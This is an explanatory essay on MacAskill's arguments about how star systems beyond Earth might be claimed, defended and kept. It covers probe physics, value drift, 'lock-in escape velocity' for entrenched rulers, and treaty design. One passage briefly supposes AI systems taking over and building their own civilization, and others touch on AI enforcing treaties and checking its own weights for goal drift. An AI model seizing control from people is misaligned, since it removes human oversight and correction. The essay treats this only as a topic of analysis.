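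The launches would take about five years with one ten-thousandth of the Sun's energy, so nobody would need to capture all of it. That fraction is still about 2 billion times the world's current energy use, or 31 doublings. An automated economy that doubled every year could get there in 31 years, though it would have to do most of its growing in space, because Earth receives far too little sunlight. Binder estimates that ordinary demand could absorb about three doublings, so somebody would probably need a special reason to continue that far.

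Energy may be the easiest requirement to meet. The probe also has to survive collisions with dust, and at 80% of the speed of light, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of about 14 tonnes of TNT. It then has to slow down at its destination and build an industrial base out of whatever it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a payload of only 30 grams for building that base, but nobody has made a machine of any size that can do it.

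Leaving first also doesn't guarantee arriving first. If one group launches at half the speed of light and another launches ten years later at 80%, the earlier group arrives first only at stars within about 13 light-years, a few dozen out of billions. An early industrial lead would therefore matter little while probes were still improving quickly, and much more once everyone could travel at nearly the same top speed.

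### Are star systems easy to defend?

MacAskill doesn't claim to know that star systems are easy to defend, and notes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. The argument holds only if defenders keep their advantage until there are no major technologies left to invent.

There are good reasons to expect the defender of a star system to have an advantage. An attacker has to carry everything across light-years, while the defender has a star's energy and all the local materials. The defender might also see the attack coming. If an attacker 10 light-years away launches weapons at 80% of the speed of light, the light from the launch arrives two and a half years before the weapons do. But at 99%, the warning shrinks to about five weeks.

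Destroying infrastructure may remain easy even if conquering a star system is hard. A one-tonne object moving at 80% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 14,000 one-megaton bombs, so large fixed installations would be vulnerable. Destroying them wouldn't give the attacker control of the system, but threatening to do so might be enough to extract payment or obedience.

Even if defenders have a tenfold advantage, a group with 1,000 star systems can probably overwhelm a neighbor with ten, unless others come to help. A group that starts with more could therefore take more, which would also make the initial division important but wouldn't preserve it.

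MacAskill imagines the probes building radio telescopes to receive instructions from home. An attacker who could forge those instructions might capture a star system without a fight. The probes would have the same problem as a chip with a permanent key, since their makers would have to choose a method of checking signatures that no later AI system could break.

### Would the first owners keep what they had?

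Settlers could lose control even if no one conquered them. If two settlements were 1,000 light-years apart, one would wait 2,000 years for the other to answer a question. In that time they might come to want quite different things, and the group that sent them might no longer exist in any meaningful sense.

MacAskill thinks technology could prevent much of this drift. Digital minds don't have to die, and people could design their successors to share their values. An AI system that enforced a constitution could compare itself with a stored copy of its original weights to check that its goals had not changed.

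These methods would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose each star system has a small chance per century of changing hands through war, drift or a mistake. For half the systems to stay with their original owners for a million years, that chance has to be below about 0.007% per century. At 1% per century, half of them would change hands within 7,000 years.

Owners could also trade. MacAskill accepts this but thinks the starting distribution would still strongly influence the final one, because people who begin with more have more to trade. This seems right for shares of wealth, but trade could greatly change what happens in each star system, since someone who cared about one particular use could buy the right to it from owners who didn't.

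### Lock-in escape velocity

A government whose power would otherwise be short-lived could keep it long enough to matter here through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". It would use each secure period, starting with ten years, to obtain one twice as long. This works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough.

| Chance of losing power in each period | Still in power after ten periods (about 10,000 years) | Still in power in the very long run |
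|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | Close to 0% |
| 10% at first, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, power lasts a long time but eventually ends. In the second row, the danger shrinks so quickly that most of it has passed after a few periods. The point of no return can therefore come early, before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A group could also begin by securing only its own position and fix particular laws or values later.

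MacAskill thinks an attempt of this kind is reasonably likely. Rulers have often tried to hold on to power, and rapid technological change would give them new reasons to do so, such as preventing terrorists from getting new weapons. But each stage gives rivals time to respond, and the ruler has to keep solving problems that nobody has faced before. No government has yet shown that its risk of failure can keep falling in this way.

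The same mechanism could give a satellite operator a lasting position in space, even though its satellites would be gone within a few years. A company that builds enough rockets to maintain a million satellites could use those rockets to start mining or manufacturing beyond Earth before anyone else, and it might keep that head start. However, SpaceX's license gives it no right to such a position, and competitors could still build their own rockets.

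### Do present actions wash out?

A common objection to trying to influence the distant future is that the effects of present actions fade over very long periods, because empires fall and beliefs change. People who hold this view often make an exception for human extinction, because it can't be undone.

MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilization eventually. Even if all life on Earth ended, MacAskill gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If each kind of replacement has a 50% chance, there is a 25% chance that nobody replaces humanity. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilization lives here, and anyone who thinks that matters already accepts that one civilization's future can be better than another's.

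The same applies to people who worry about AI taking over, since AI systems would probably continue to build some kind of civilization. People who prefer a human one are predicting that its distant future would be better. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think that people can make such predictions about AI and humans but not about, say, two rival countries.

MacAskill also argues that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably only until it settles in a slot. Death, new inventions and competition have driven most of history's upheavals, and advanced AI could weaken all three. He expects events in this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be.

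This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can last, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell which actions will help. The traders who stopped at the falls of the James River had a lasting effect on where people in Virginia live, but they could not have planned it. Similarly, the rules for dividing up star systems might matter for millions of years without anyone today knowing whether an auction or equal shares would turn out better. Avoiding a single permanent ruler is a safer aim, because others can then correct mistakes.

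### Agreeing before the race starts

A treaty could change this first-come allocation before anyone has much to lose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a race for resources beyond Earth among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring. It recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims, because some agreements may be possible only before one side is clearly ahead.

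Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning the race, and the winner takes everything. Each values all the stars at 100 and half of them at 95, since half a galaxy is more than anyone can easily use. Racing is worth 50 to each on average and sharing is worth 95, so both should agree to share. Once one country knows it will win, it no longer has a selfish reason to agree, even though it gains only 5 by refusing.

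Existing law is a weak starting point. The Outer Space Treaty forbids national claims but has no rule for dividing resources among those who use them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have treated the resources of the solar system as common property, but none of the countries that launch their own astronauts has ratified it. A US law from 2015 lets American companies own what they extract in space.

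Enforcing a treaty is harder still, because a country with a much larger economy could launch a few small probes in secret, and nobody could call them back. MacAskill suggests that countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty indefinitely, provided each side could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. Such verification requires a far better understanding of how a model's weights determine its behavior than anyone has now. Indefinite enforcement would also make errors in the treaty very hard to correct, so countries might prefer a temporary ban on launches to other stars while they work out a permanent division.
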